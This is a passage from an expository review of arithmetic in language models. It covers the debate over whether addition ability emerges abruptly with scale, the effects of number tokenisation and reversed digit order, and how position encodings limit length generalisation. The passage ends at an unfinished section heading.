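Wei and colleagues also rescored some tasks with measures that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, and the gains remained abrupt. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), lists arithmetic among the tasks where a jump remains under such measures. But BLEU and ROUGE give credit for matching words, and a number is a single word. If the right answer is 8025, then 8015 gets no credit for its three correct digits. In arithmetic these measures work much like exact match, so a jump that appears under both is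 weak evidence that the scoring rule didn't cause it.

Berti and colleagues have a better objection to edit distance itself: it is a poor measure of how close an answer is in value. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit, and so an edit distance of one, yet it is off by 7,000. Conversely, 7999 differs from 8000 in every digit but is off by only 1. If a model's tokenizer treats 9724 as one token, every wrong number that also fits in a single token has an edit distance of one.

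Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the score is for. Edit distance would be a bad way to decide whether to trust a model with accounts, because it counts 2724 as close to 9724. But Schaeffer and colleagues used it to find out whether the models had been improving before exact match showed any gains. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that the thousands digit is worth more than the units digit. A model that goes from getting half the digits right to getting four in five right has changed, even if it is still useless as a calculator.

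Wei replied that exact match is the score people care about, because someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thought that partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would not help test whether a model can add. Koyejo disagreed in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, suggesting that researchers ask how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third.

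These positions are compatible. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete in training. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. Both changes are real, and the sudden one matters to anyone who needs the athlete to clear the hurdle.

### Graph axes and forecasts

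Each side has accused the other of using misleading graphs. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy in their larger tests on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up as much height as one from 0.01% to 0.1%. Berti and colleagues object that this flattens the disputed jump, since accuracy on some of the longer answers still went from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size. The objection is fair, although very small scores would be invisible on an ordinary axis. Critics of emergence had complained that a logarithmic axis for model size makes gradual growth look abrupt. Wei redrew the BIG-Bench arithmetic graph with an ordinary axis for model size, and the rise between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters was still there.

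Predicting a larger model's exact-match score would be a better test than examining the shape of a curve. If exact match is a known function of a smoothly changing quantity, researchers should be able to measure that quantity in small models, extend the trend and predict the larger model's score before anyone trains it. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this, and that the loss measurements in his own paper had not made it possible. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict when a score will rise abruptly, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

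Barak gives a reason why forecasting may stay difficult in general. Many useful tasks require a model to get every one of a series of steps right, and researchers may not know what the steps are until a model has solved the task. This should be less of a problem for arithmetic than for most tasks, because the steps of addition are already known and researchers can score each digit and carry separately. But Schaeffer and colleagues analysed existing models and did not try to forecast a larger one, so their success in explaining the old curves does not answer Wei's challenge.

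### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argued that researchers should compare models by their loss rather than their size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the tasks, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

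Two of those four tasks were English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The other two, MMLU and C-Eval, were multiple-choice examinations. To test whether the scoring rule had caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the examinations using the probability the model gave to the right option, which can rise gradually. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities for all the options. Under both scores, performance on the examinations still began to improve markedly at about the same loss.

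This is good evidence that not every threshold comes from all-or-nothing scoring. It has little bearing on arithmetic, because Du and colleagues did not apply the continuous scores to GSM8K. They scored its word problems only by exact match on the final answer, after the model had written out its reasoning. A model has to get several steps right to reach that answer, so the effect Schaeffer and colleagues describe could account for some or all of the flat stretch.

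If a model's abilities depend on its loss, a threshold in size is only a by-product of how long developers train their models. A smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text, and should then have the same abilities.

### Training the same model 200 times

Nearly all of these graphs show one training run for each model size. A run's starting parameters and data order are random, determined by a number called the random seed, and a different seed can give a different result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) investigated how much this matters by training small transformers from scratch hundreds of times at each size.

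Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers and the width of each layer separately, and tested the models on two tasks. In the first, the model received two numbers and had to count from one to the other. They trained it on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested it on sequences of 60, with 250 random seeds for each model size. In the second, the model added numbers of up to 35 digits in training and 40 digits in the test, with 200 seeds for each size. The models wrote the sums in reversed format, lowest digit first, and had index hints, which are marker tokens that show which digits have the same place value.

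At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed on the longer sums and one that did well, with few in between. As the models grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. But the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right mostly rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs.

This can look like emergence. Suppose, for example, that 30% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next, and that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%. The average score over all runs then rises from about 31% to 56%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a leap from 5% to 90%. In the actual counting experiment, Zhao and colleagues found a sharp jump with one seed and an almost straight line with another, though they had trained both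 on the same data with the same settings.

They also found a real threshold, at a smaller size than the one where most runs succeed. Highly successful runs first appeared when the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer when the number of layers was fixed. In counting, one-layer models never succeeded on the longer sequences, however wide they were, although they were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Wei and colleagues had suggested that a task with many sequential steps might need a model with enough layers to carry them out. The one-layer results fit that idea, but the minimum size was far smaller than the billions of parameters at which researchers had reported emergence.

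Zhao and colleagues tested whether exact match had created the two groups by replacing it with the highest loss on any token in the answer, averaged over the test problems. The runs still formed two groups under this continuous score, so all-or-nothing marking is not the only cause. However, the new score depends entirely on the worst token in each answer, so a model that reliably fails on one digit scores badly however well it predicts the other 39. Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended a score that counts all tokens equally. Zhao and colleagues avoided averaging over tokens because errors were rare and an average would have hidden them. The two papers disagree partly about whether one persistent error in a long sum should count heavily.

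It is uncertain how far these findings apply to GPT-3. Training a model of that size hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took a pretrained model with 500 million parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last layer to random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and examination questions. With a suitable mixture, the runs again split into two groups, but these differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format. The addition experiment also tested numbers longer than those in the training data, while GPT-3's training data probably included many sums as long as those in its tests. Chance could have made the difference between the 13-billion-parameter model and GPT-3 larger or smaller than usual, and one run of each is not enough to tell which.

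Studies of many models avoid this dependence on single runs. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two sets of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. On 12 tests, including GSM8K and a set of hard mathematics problems, Sun and Wang found gradual changes with size and no sharp transitions. But combining models from many developers can hide jumps, because the overall curve will rise gradually if each family of models improves suddenly at a different size.

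### What remains of the claim for arithmetic

Models can now do simple arithmetic at smaller sizes than the original claim gave. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that LLaMA 3 8B, which has about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 100% on a set of simple additions and on a set of simple subtractions. OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 98.5% on both. These were base models, without further training on instructions or arithmetic. The GPT-3 model of similar size had failed most two-digit additions. The far smaller NanoGPT models of Lee and colleagues learned three-digit addition perfectly when trained on sums alone.

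Short sums therefore do not require a large number of parameters. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters because it had to learn addition from general text, of which sums are a small part, with the training methods of 2020. Zhao and colleagues mention a similar finding by Snell and colleagues (2024), that fine-tuning on an emergent task can make the ability appear in smaller models. This suggests that the smaller models had the capacity for the task but had seen too few examples of it.

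The formula $p^L$ gives a rough estimate of how much of GPT-3's jump came from exact-match scoring. The table gives the accuracy per digit, in per cent, that would produce the scores reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* for addition with 50 solved examples. The conversion assumes that errors are independent and that a sum has as many digits as the numbers added, though many sums have one more.

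| Digits in each number | 13B model, implied accuracy per digit | GPT-3, implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74 | 100 |
| 3 | 44 | 93 |
| 4 | 25 | 71 |
| 5 | 22 | 62 |

On three-digit sums, the rise from 8% to 80% becomes a rise from 44% to 93% per digit. A random guess at a digit is right about 10% of the time, so the smaller model was already well above chance. On four-digit sums, where it scored only 0.4%, it would have got about a quarter of the digits right. Exact match hid this progress and made the later gain look as if it started near zero. The gain was still large, but without models of intermediate size, nobody can tell how gradual it was.

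The scoring rule explains much less of the decline with length. If GPT-3 had kept its 93% accuracy per digit on longer numbers, it would have scored about 75% on four-digit additions and 70% on five-digit ones. It actually scored 25.5% and 9.3%. Longer answers give a model more chances to make a mistake, but GPT-3 also became much less accurate on each digit as the numbers got longer.

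## How numbers are split into tokens and in which order digits are written

GPT-3 may lose accuracy on longer numbers partly because its tokeniser splits numbers irregularly. The tokeniser uses byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text. Common numbers end up as one token, while rarer ones stay split into several. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found no clear pattern in which three-digit numbers have their own token, so 710 may have one when 711 does not. Two four-digit numbers can therefore be split in different places, and the model has to learn how many digits each token holds and their place values.

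### One number, four tokenisers

Developers of many later models made the splits regular. The table shows four ways to split 8302080. The split in the first row is an invented example, since the real one depends on the text used to build the tokeniser.

| Method | Tokens | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Byte pair encoding | 83 · 020 · 80 | GPT-3, GPT-J, Claude 2.1 |
| Single digits | 8 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 0 · 8 · 0 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Qwen |
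| Threes from the left | 830 · 208 · 0 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 |
| Threes from the right | 8 · 302 · 080 | Trinity Large |

Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models still give each digit its own token, while OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse's results as the reason for grouping digits from the right.

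Grouping from the left is regular, but it can put the same place value in different tokens. Take 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536. Cut from the left, it becomes

830 · 208 · 0 + 352 · 945 · 6 = 118 · 315 · 36.

The first token of each operand counts tens of thousands, but the first token of the answer counts hundreds of thousands. Adding the first tokens gives 1182. The 118 goes into the answer's first token, while the 2, which a carry raises to 3, has to start the second. Cut from the right, the same sum is

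8 · 302 · 080 + 3 · 529 · 456 = 11 · 831 · 536.

Here each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens in the same place, as in column addition with groups instead of digits. Operands of different lengths cause the same problem as a longer answer. For example, grouping from the left splits 35,294,561 into 352 · 945 · 61 and 8,302,080 into 830 · 208 · 0, so the last token holds tens and units in the first number but only units in the second.

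### Adding commas for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Singh and Strouse tested whether grouping digits from the right would help OpenAI's models. OpenAI's interface accepted text rather than tokens, so they controlled the grouping by putting commas in the numbers. No token combined digits with a comma, so each comma forced a token boundary. They tested the models on 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, each preceded by eight solved examples in the same format. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% without commas to 97.8% with them. GPT-4's rose from 84.4% to 98.9%, or from 14 mistakes to one.

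Spaces, full stops and hash signs in the same places worked about as well as commas, even though numbers are rarely written like 8#302#080. Commas therefore probably didn't help just because GPT-3.5 was trained on more sums written with them, as long numbers usually are. Commas also lengthen the text and so give the model more computation before it finishes its answer, but accuracy did not recover when Singh and Strouse added tokens without changing the grouping.

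They then gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 additions with controlled lengths. Nearly all the harm from grouping digits from the left was in the 400 sums whose answer was longer than both operands, so its tokens lined up with neither. GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of these right. It made only 56 mistakes on the other 900 sums. Two-thirds of those 900 had operands of different lengths, whose tokens did not line up with each other, but the answer's tokens still lined up with those of the longer operand.

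Apart from a few malformed replies, the wrong answers to those 400 sums always had the first three digits right and the fourth, which is the first digit of the answer's second token, wrong. Later digits were sometimes wrong too. In the example above, the fourth digit is the 3 in 315. It comes from the operands' first tokens but has to go in the answer's second, which may be why the model got it wrong. The errors in the fourth digit were spread fairly evenly over different amounts, whereas a missed carry would make it wrong by exactly 1.

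Carries seem to explain most of the remaining mistakes. Whether or not the numbers had commas, nearly all of these mistakes were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token would be added.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran a cleaner version of the experiment on an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which let them change the tokens without adding characters. On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, the model's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when they grouped the digits from the right, even though its tokeniser always groups from the left.

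GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the examples in the prompt repeated each problem with commas before answering it, the model did nearly as well as when the original problem had commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped less. The problem persisted in later models. The effect weakened in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-5's accuracy on long sums still rises and falls in a three-digit cycle.

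### How many digits to write at once

The number of digits per token also affects how easily a model learns to add. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers on three-digit addition and separately varied how the operands and the answer were split into tokens. Models that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly with every random seed. Models that wrote it as a single token often failed to learn the task well, however the operands were split. A model that writes 578 as one token has to get all three digits right at once, and in training it receives no credit for getting only two right.

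How the operands were split into tokens also mattered, at least in the best runs. Among models that wrote the answer as one token, those given the operands as single digits averaged 98.9%, and those given them as whole numbers averaged 85.3%. Misaligned digit groups cannot explain this gap, because every number in the experiment fits in one token.

Splitting numbers into single digits also reduces the training data a model needs. In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters from scratch on numbers of up to ten digits. Models with one digit per token reached a given accuracy with fewer examples than models with two or three. They attribute this to each token appearing far more often in training when there are ten number tokens than when there are a thousand. For addition,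 the difference mostly disappeared when they fine-tuned pretrained models whose own tokeniser groups digits.

Comparisons of arithmetic between language models can partly reflect differences in how their tokenisers split numbers. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning. Only 11 described how the models split numbers, and another 83 compared models that split them differently without describing how.

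### Marking the place of each digit

Even when each digit is its own token, a model must work out which digits belong in the same column. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) tested whether writing numbers differently would make this easier. They fine-tuned T5, a pretrained model from Google, on 1,000 additions in each of several formats. The table gives results for the version with 220 million parameters, tested on numbers about as long as the longest in its training data.

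| Format | 832 becomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary numeral | 832 | Zero from 5 digits |
| Spaces | 8 3 2 | Zero at 15 digits |
| Underscores | 8_3_2 | Zero at 15 digits |
| Zeros to a fixed length | 0 8 3 2 | About 20% at 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, failure at 20 |
| Place markers | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

T5's tokeniser splits ordinary numerals irregularly, so the model has to learn what each token stands for. Putting spaces between the digits solves that problem, but the model still has to count the digits to the right of a 3 to determine whether it means thirty or three hundred. A place marker next to the digit supplies this information.

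The format mostly affected how much training data the model needed. With ten million examples of up to 30 digits, almost every format exceeded 99.9% accuracy, and even ordinary numerals reached 97.9%. The model's failure on five-digit sums after 1,000 examples therefore doesn't show that it can't learn them.

The best-known result of this work, accurate addition and subtraction of numbers with up to 60 digits, comes from models that trained on numbers of the same lengths. It shows that models can learn long sums, but it does not measure length generalisation. To test that, Nogueira and colleagues trained T5 models on numbers with up to 50 digits and tested them on numbers with 60. The model with 3 billion parameters got 98.8% of the additions right, the one with 770 million got 44.2%, and the one with 220 million got 86.2%. The middle-sized model did worst, which suggests that chance played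 a large part. In similar tests, accuracy changed by 20 to 40 percentage points when they generated the training data with a different random seed.

The success at 60 digits also depended on training with very long numbers. All three models scored zero on 20-digit numbers after training on up to 15 digits. When the 770-million-parameter model trained on up to 30 digits, it got 20–50% of 60-digit sums right, and raising the number of examples from 100,000 to ten million did not help. It could still skip digits, even though the markers show where each one belongs. In one answer it wrote the markers in order from 10e60 down to 10e38, then skipped ten digits to 10e27 and continued correctly to the units.

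### Writing the lowest digit first

In the formats above, the model still writes the highest digit first, although carries move up from the lowest. The reversed format starts with the lowest digit. Lee and colleagues reversed only the answer and left the operands as they were, so 4768 + 3257 = 8025 becomes 4768+3257=5208. The model can then write the digits in the order column addition produces them.

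The model does not write down the carries, but it can work out each one from the previous column alone. If that column's two digits add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there is none. If they add up to 9, there is a carry when the answer digit written for that column is 0 and none when it is 9. In this example, the 7 and 2 in the hundreds add up to 9 and the model has written 0 for that column, so the thousands receive a carry.

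NanoGPT learned addition from fewer examples when the digits were written in reverse order. On three-digit addition in the usual order, its accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. In the reversed order, it went from failing to near-perfect accuracy between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. As the sums grew to five, seven and ten digits, the usual order required more and more examples, while the number required for the reversed order stayed about the same.

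Lee and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned to add column by column. They replaced the first two digits of an answer with wrong ones and let the model write the third. In the reversed format, the third digit was always within 1 of the correct digit and was exactly right 81% of the time. The model was therefore adding the right two digits and sometimes getting the carry wrong, as expected when the earlier digits are wrong. A model trained in the usual order came within 1 only 62% of the time.

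The structure of addition may explain the sudden rise. Consider a table with 100 rows and 100 columns in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $i + j$. The table has rank 2, meaning that every row is a combination of the same two rows, so a small share of the entries determines the rest. Algorithms that fill in such tables fail when given too few entries and almost always succeed above a threshold. For two-digit addition, one such algorithm and NanoGPT both became nearly perfect at about 1,500 examples. But the algorithm cannot fill in a row with no known entries, whereas NanoGPT could add numbers that were missing from its training data, so it must have learned in some other way.

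Reversing the digits of answers can be a disadvantage for models already trained on a lot of ordinary arithmetic. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Davinci, a GPT-3 model, on 1,000 examples, reversing the answers raised its accuracy on addition from 34% to 80.9% but lowered it on subtraction from 84.8% to 66%. Subtraction may have suffered because the model had to unlearn the usual order.

The reversed format also did not enable NanoGPT to add numbers of new lengths. The model mentioned earlier that performed poorly on a length missing from its training data used this format. It was trained on one-digit and three-digit sums and could not add two-digit or four-digit numbers. It had apparently learned to apply the column rule only at positions where it had seen those digits in training. NanoGPT uses absolute position encoding, and the units digit of the first operand is the third token in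 a three-digit sum but the second in a two-digit one.

In Nogueira and colleagues' tests on longer numbers, reversing the answer hurt accuracy. The 220-million-parameter T5 scored 86.2% on 60-digit additions with the answer in the usual order and zero with it reversed. They suspect that the usual order helps because the model has to fix the answer's length at the start, when it writes the highest place marker. A model that begins with the units can leave the length open and stop at one it was trained on.

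### Fixed and shifting positions

In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) tried two approaches to a model that ties its rule to positions: making the positions reliable and making them useless.

Researchers trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small on 300,000 multiplications of numbers with up to five digits. To make digit positions reliable, they padded every number with zeros to the same length. On products of two five-digit numbers, the model scored 1% in the usual format, 2% with the answer's digits reversed, 59% with padding and 100% with both. When the maximum was raised to 15 digits, using both changes gave at least 99% on numbers of up to 12 digits and 84% on products of two 15-digit numbers, all without intermediate steps.

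These scores are remarkable for such a small model, but every length in the test was also in the training data. The method is also less robust than the scores suggest. When Shen and colleagues raised the maximum to 20 digits without changing the rest of the setup, accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell to 2%. They had not tuned the settings and thought that more data might help. Using fixed-length numbers also cannot help with longer ones, because training on 15 places includes no examples of a sixteenth.

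To make positions useless, Shen and colleagues inserted spaces at random between the characters of addition problems, so that a digit's position no longer revealed its place value. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on numbers of two to ten digits, with the sum of each column written out before the answer. Without the spaces, it got every ten-digit test problem right and every 11-digit one wrong, typically because it left out digits and stopped after ten columns. With them, it scored 99% at 11 digits, 9% at 12 and zero at 13. (A format that repeated the remaining digits at every step reached 96% at 12 digits and 55% at 13.)

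Besides the small gain of one extra digit, varied spacing helped the model use what it had learned in a new context. Shen and colleagues trained models on written dialogues in which a student asks for a sum, with few examples of four- and five-digit numbers, and added 120,000 bare sums, which had no dialogue around them. The model trained with evenly spaced bare sums got 98% of five-digit sums right in the bare format but only 12% in a dialogue, no better than a model trained without bare sums. The model trained with varied spacing got 82% right in a dialogue.

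### The failure that remains

Changing the token size does not solve failures on longer numbers either. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion parameters on numbers of up to ten digits, then tested it on 5,000 additions in which one operand had 11 to 15 digits. It got none of them right. The mistakes often followed a pattern. A fine-tuned model with single-digit tokens answered 8,318,686,351 when given 83,186,863,480 + 3. It had dropped the final 0 and added 3 to the remaining ten digits. Models with two-digit tokens made the same kind of mistake, ignoring the last token instead of the last digit.

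A better format can prevent the errors caused by misaligned digit groups, greatly reduce the number of examples a model needs, and let it handle carries in the order they arise. These changes improve performance on sums of familiar length, and they account for most of the impressive scores on long numbers. The model that added 3 to the wrong digit added correctly but failed to find the units column in a number one digit longer than any it had trained on. None of these formats reliably taught a model to find that column in longer numbers.

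## How position encodings limit addition to the trained length

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, divide each step of an addition into finding the two digits that belong together and adding them to the carry. (This is not the Zhou group that compared token sizes.) The adding has only 200 cases, because each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two, and two-digit sums already include them all. Finding the digits is harder to extend to longer numbers because their positions change with the length.

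### Where the matching digits stand

Suppose a model reads and writes numbers units digit first, with one token per digit. It receives 478 + 356 as 874+653=, so the two units digits are the first and fifth tokens. If both numbers have 20 digits, the units digits are the first and 22nd tokens.

In a model with learned absolute positions, each position in the sequence has its own vector, or list of numbers, which the model adds to the embedding of the token there. Training adjusts a vector only if some example is long enough to use it. A sum of two five-digit numbers takes at most 18 tokens, including the signs and a six-digit answer. If a model trains on nothing longer, its vector for position 19 is never adjusted. The second number's units digit also appears only between positions 3 and 11 during training.

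Relative encodings use the distance between two tokens instead, but this distance also changes with the length of the numbers. When both numbers have $n$ digits, the model has to look back $n$ tokens for the matching digit in the second number and $2n + 1$ tokens for the one in the first. These distances are 5 and 11 tokens for five-digit numbers, but 20 and 41 for 20-digit numbers. Learning to look back 11 tokens doesn't necessarily teach a model to look back 41.

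### From five digits to fifteen

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained models to add numbers of up to five digits and tested them on numbers of up to 20 digits. The models were encoders, which read the whole problem and produce all the digits of the answer at once. Some had ordinary layers, while others applied one layer repeatedly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three random seeds, for models using the relative encoding that worked best.

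| Positions | Model | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Best of four | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative | Ordinary, 6 layers | 100 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 21.3 |
| Relative | Ordinary, 10 layers | 98.9 | 74.6 | 47.3 | 0.4 |
| Relative | Repeated, 6 layers | 92.1 | 70.6 | 31.2 | 0.1 |
| Relative | Repeated, 10 layers | 100 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 18.2 |

All the models got every sum right at the trained lengths. The models with absolute positions failed when given one extra digit, while the best models with relative positions were nearly perfect at three times the trained length. The benefit of relative positions was uneven, since adding layers made the ordinary transformer worse but improved the one with repeated layers.

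Relative positions tell the model which digits are neighbours, so they might have helped with carrying rather than with finding digits. Jelassi and colleagues tested this with a form of addition that ignores carries, so that 99 and 35 give 24. The model with absolute positions still scored only 5.3% at six digits and zero at ten, while the one with relative positions scored 90.5% at ten and 78.1% at 20, which shows that carrying was not the obstacle. On the longer problems, the absolute model usually got the five leftmost digits right, because it had learned the rule only for the places where it had seen digits in training.

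During training, models with absolute position encodings learned each digit of the answer separately, while those with relative encodings learned the first and last digits early and all the others together, as one would expect if they were learning a single rule.

A model with absolute position encodings got 73.3% of ten-digit problems right when it had to give only the last two digits of the sum. This suggests that untrained positions don't fully explain the failures on longer numbers. The model could evidently find some digits in unfamiliar positions, as long as it didn't also have to write its answer in them. Jelassi and colleagues concluded that answers of varying length cause much of the difficulty.

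The layout of the problems also favoured relative positions. Jelassi and colleagues padded every number with blank tokens to the length of the test numbers. When the two operands were equally long, their matching digits were as far apart in training as in the test, so the model never had to look back over a new distance. This probably explains part of the success at 15 digits. The padding was not enough for multiplication, where the same encodings failed almost as soon as the numbers got longer.

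### Why a relative rule can extend

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, compared absolute and relative position encodings on a task with no arithmetic. They trained a one-layer model on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. With learned absolute positions, its accuracy fell from 100% at familiar lengths to about 7% at new ones, where guessing would give 5%. With rotary encoding, a relative method common in open language models, it scored 83% at 48 tokens.

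The reason lies in how attention works. The current token supplies a query vector $q$ and each token in view supplies a key vector $k$, and the larger their product, the more the model draws on that token. Rotary encoding turns the query at position $n$ through an angle proportional to $n$, and the key at position $t$ through an angle proportional to $t$. If $R_n$ stands for the first rotation, then

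$$(R_n q)^\top (R_t k) = q^\top R_{t-n}\, k.$$

Only the difference $t - n$ remains, so a rule such as "attend to the token three places back" gives the same score at position 1,000 as at position 10. The model does not need to relearn the rule at each position.

When a model learns a vector for each absolute position, the vectors for positions beyond the longest training sequence never affect the training loss, so they stay at their random starting values or shrink towards zero, depending on the training method. On longer sequences, the model kept attending to a position inside the trained range. Stretching the trained vectors over the longer sequence did not help.

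The slow decline with rotary encoding has a separate cause. Attention is a share of a fixed total, so every extra token takes a little away from the right one. If each competing token gets on average a fraction $r$ of the target's attention, the target's share among $L$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,r}.$$

With $r$ at 2%, for example, the share falls from 77% among 16 tokens to 52% among 48.

This explanation covers rules about a fixed distance, but in ordinary addition the distance grows with the length of the numbers. Nevermann and Gros (2026) tested changes in distance in *Distance generalization in transformers*. They trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, keeping the input at 256 tokens so that every position was familiar. When they changed the delay, the model with rotary encoding did worst and a model with no position encoding did best. Although rotary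 encoding lets a model apply a rule at new places in the sequence, it doesn't enable the model to attend over new distances.

### Leaving position encodings out

A model can work without any position encoding because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that this is enough to recover a token's position. If an attention head spreads its attention evenly over $t$ tokens, and only the first token has the value 1 while the rest have 0, the head outputs $1/t$. Later layers can calculate distances by comparing these values.

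Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including addition, copying and sorting, with three seeds for each. They trained on problems up to length 20 and tested on problems up to length 40, unless a task needed a different limit. They compared four position encodings with no encoding. For the absolute encoding, they used position vectors from a fixed formula, because learned vectors do not exist for positions not seen in training.

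Nearly all the models did well at the lengths used in training. On longer problems, the models without position encoding ranked first across the ten tasks, slightly ahead of those with T5's relative encoding, which learns a separate adjustment for each range of distances. ALiBi, which favours nearby tokens, ranked in the middle. Rotary encoding did little better than absolute positions.

Even the top-ranked approach did not let models add numbers much longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues put the gain in length at a factor of 1.125, equivalent to going from eight digits to nine. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) describes length generalization without position encodings as extremely weak, though slightly better than with explicit encodings.

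The comparison also put absolute positions at a disadvantage. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that those models had trained only on the first positions, so the higher ones were new to them in the test. The paper finds that absolute encodings are more powerful than no position encoding when training covers all the positions. A signal of $1/t$ also makes neighboring positions hard to tell apart in a long input, since the values at positions 200 and 201 are 0.00500 and 0.00498.

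Untrained positions matter less for large pretrained models, whose training texts are much longer than most sums. Kazemnejad and colleagues pretrained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on code, using texts of 1,024 tokens. One model used ALiBi, one used rotary encoding and one had no position encoding. In preliminary tests, all three did equally well after fine-tuning on the ten tasks, because the problems were far shorter than the pretraining texts. So when a general model fails on 20-digit sums, untrained positions are unlikely to be the cause. The model may instead never have learned to match digits at that length.

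### From 40 digits to 100, in the best runs

Zhou and colleagues combined several methods to help small transformers find matching digits. They wrote all numbers lowest digit first and put index hints beside the digits. Before reversal, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1 with these hints. They also used FIRE, a relative encoding that measures each distance in proportion to the current position, on a logarithmic scale, so the result never exceeds 1, however long the input. In training, they numbered the tokens with random rising sequences, such as 3, 8, 9, 15 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4, so that training also covered large position numbers.

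Researchers in one study trained models with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. With one relative position encoding, the best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. With rotary encoding, another relative encoding or no encoding, accuracy fell visibly beyond 60 digits even in the best runs.

Every encoding failed on longer numbers without the index hints. On 11-digit sums, models trained on ten digits without hints often summed digits next to the correct ones. Zhou and colleagues then wrote each pair of matching digits side by side, so that the model no longer had to search for them. This did not improve length generalisation, because the model now put its results in places next to the correct ones in the answer. The model has to track the column in the answer as well as in the operands.

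Success at 100 digits also depended heavily on chance. All ten runs with FIRE used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They all reached almost zero training loss and perfect accuracy at the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums ranged from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Changing the order of the data also made a large difference, although some starting weights gave good results with any order. A model with 268 million parameters was no more consistent, while one with only 5 million reached 80% accuracy at 100 digits.

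These runs show that many different rules fit the sums of up to 40 digits. Neither the training loss nor a test at lengths seen in training shows which rule a model has learned. Zhao and colleagues later found a similar split between successful and failed runs.

Apart from two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and errors were about as common with a carry as without. Jelassi and colleagues had found that carries did matter for one of their models, which failed on 20-digit sums almost only when there were at least three carries, two of them in a row. The results may differ because their encoders produced the whole answer at once, whereas the models of Zhou and colleagues wrote the lowest digit first and could compute each carry as they went.

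### Giving matching digits the same number

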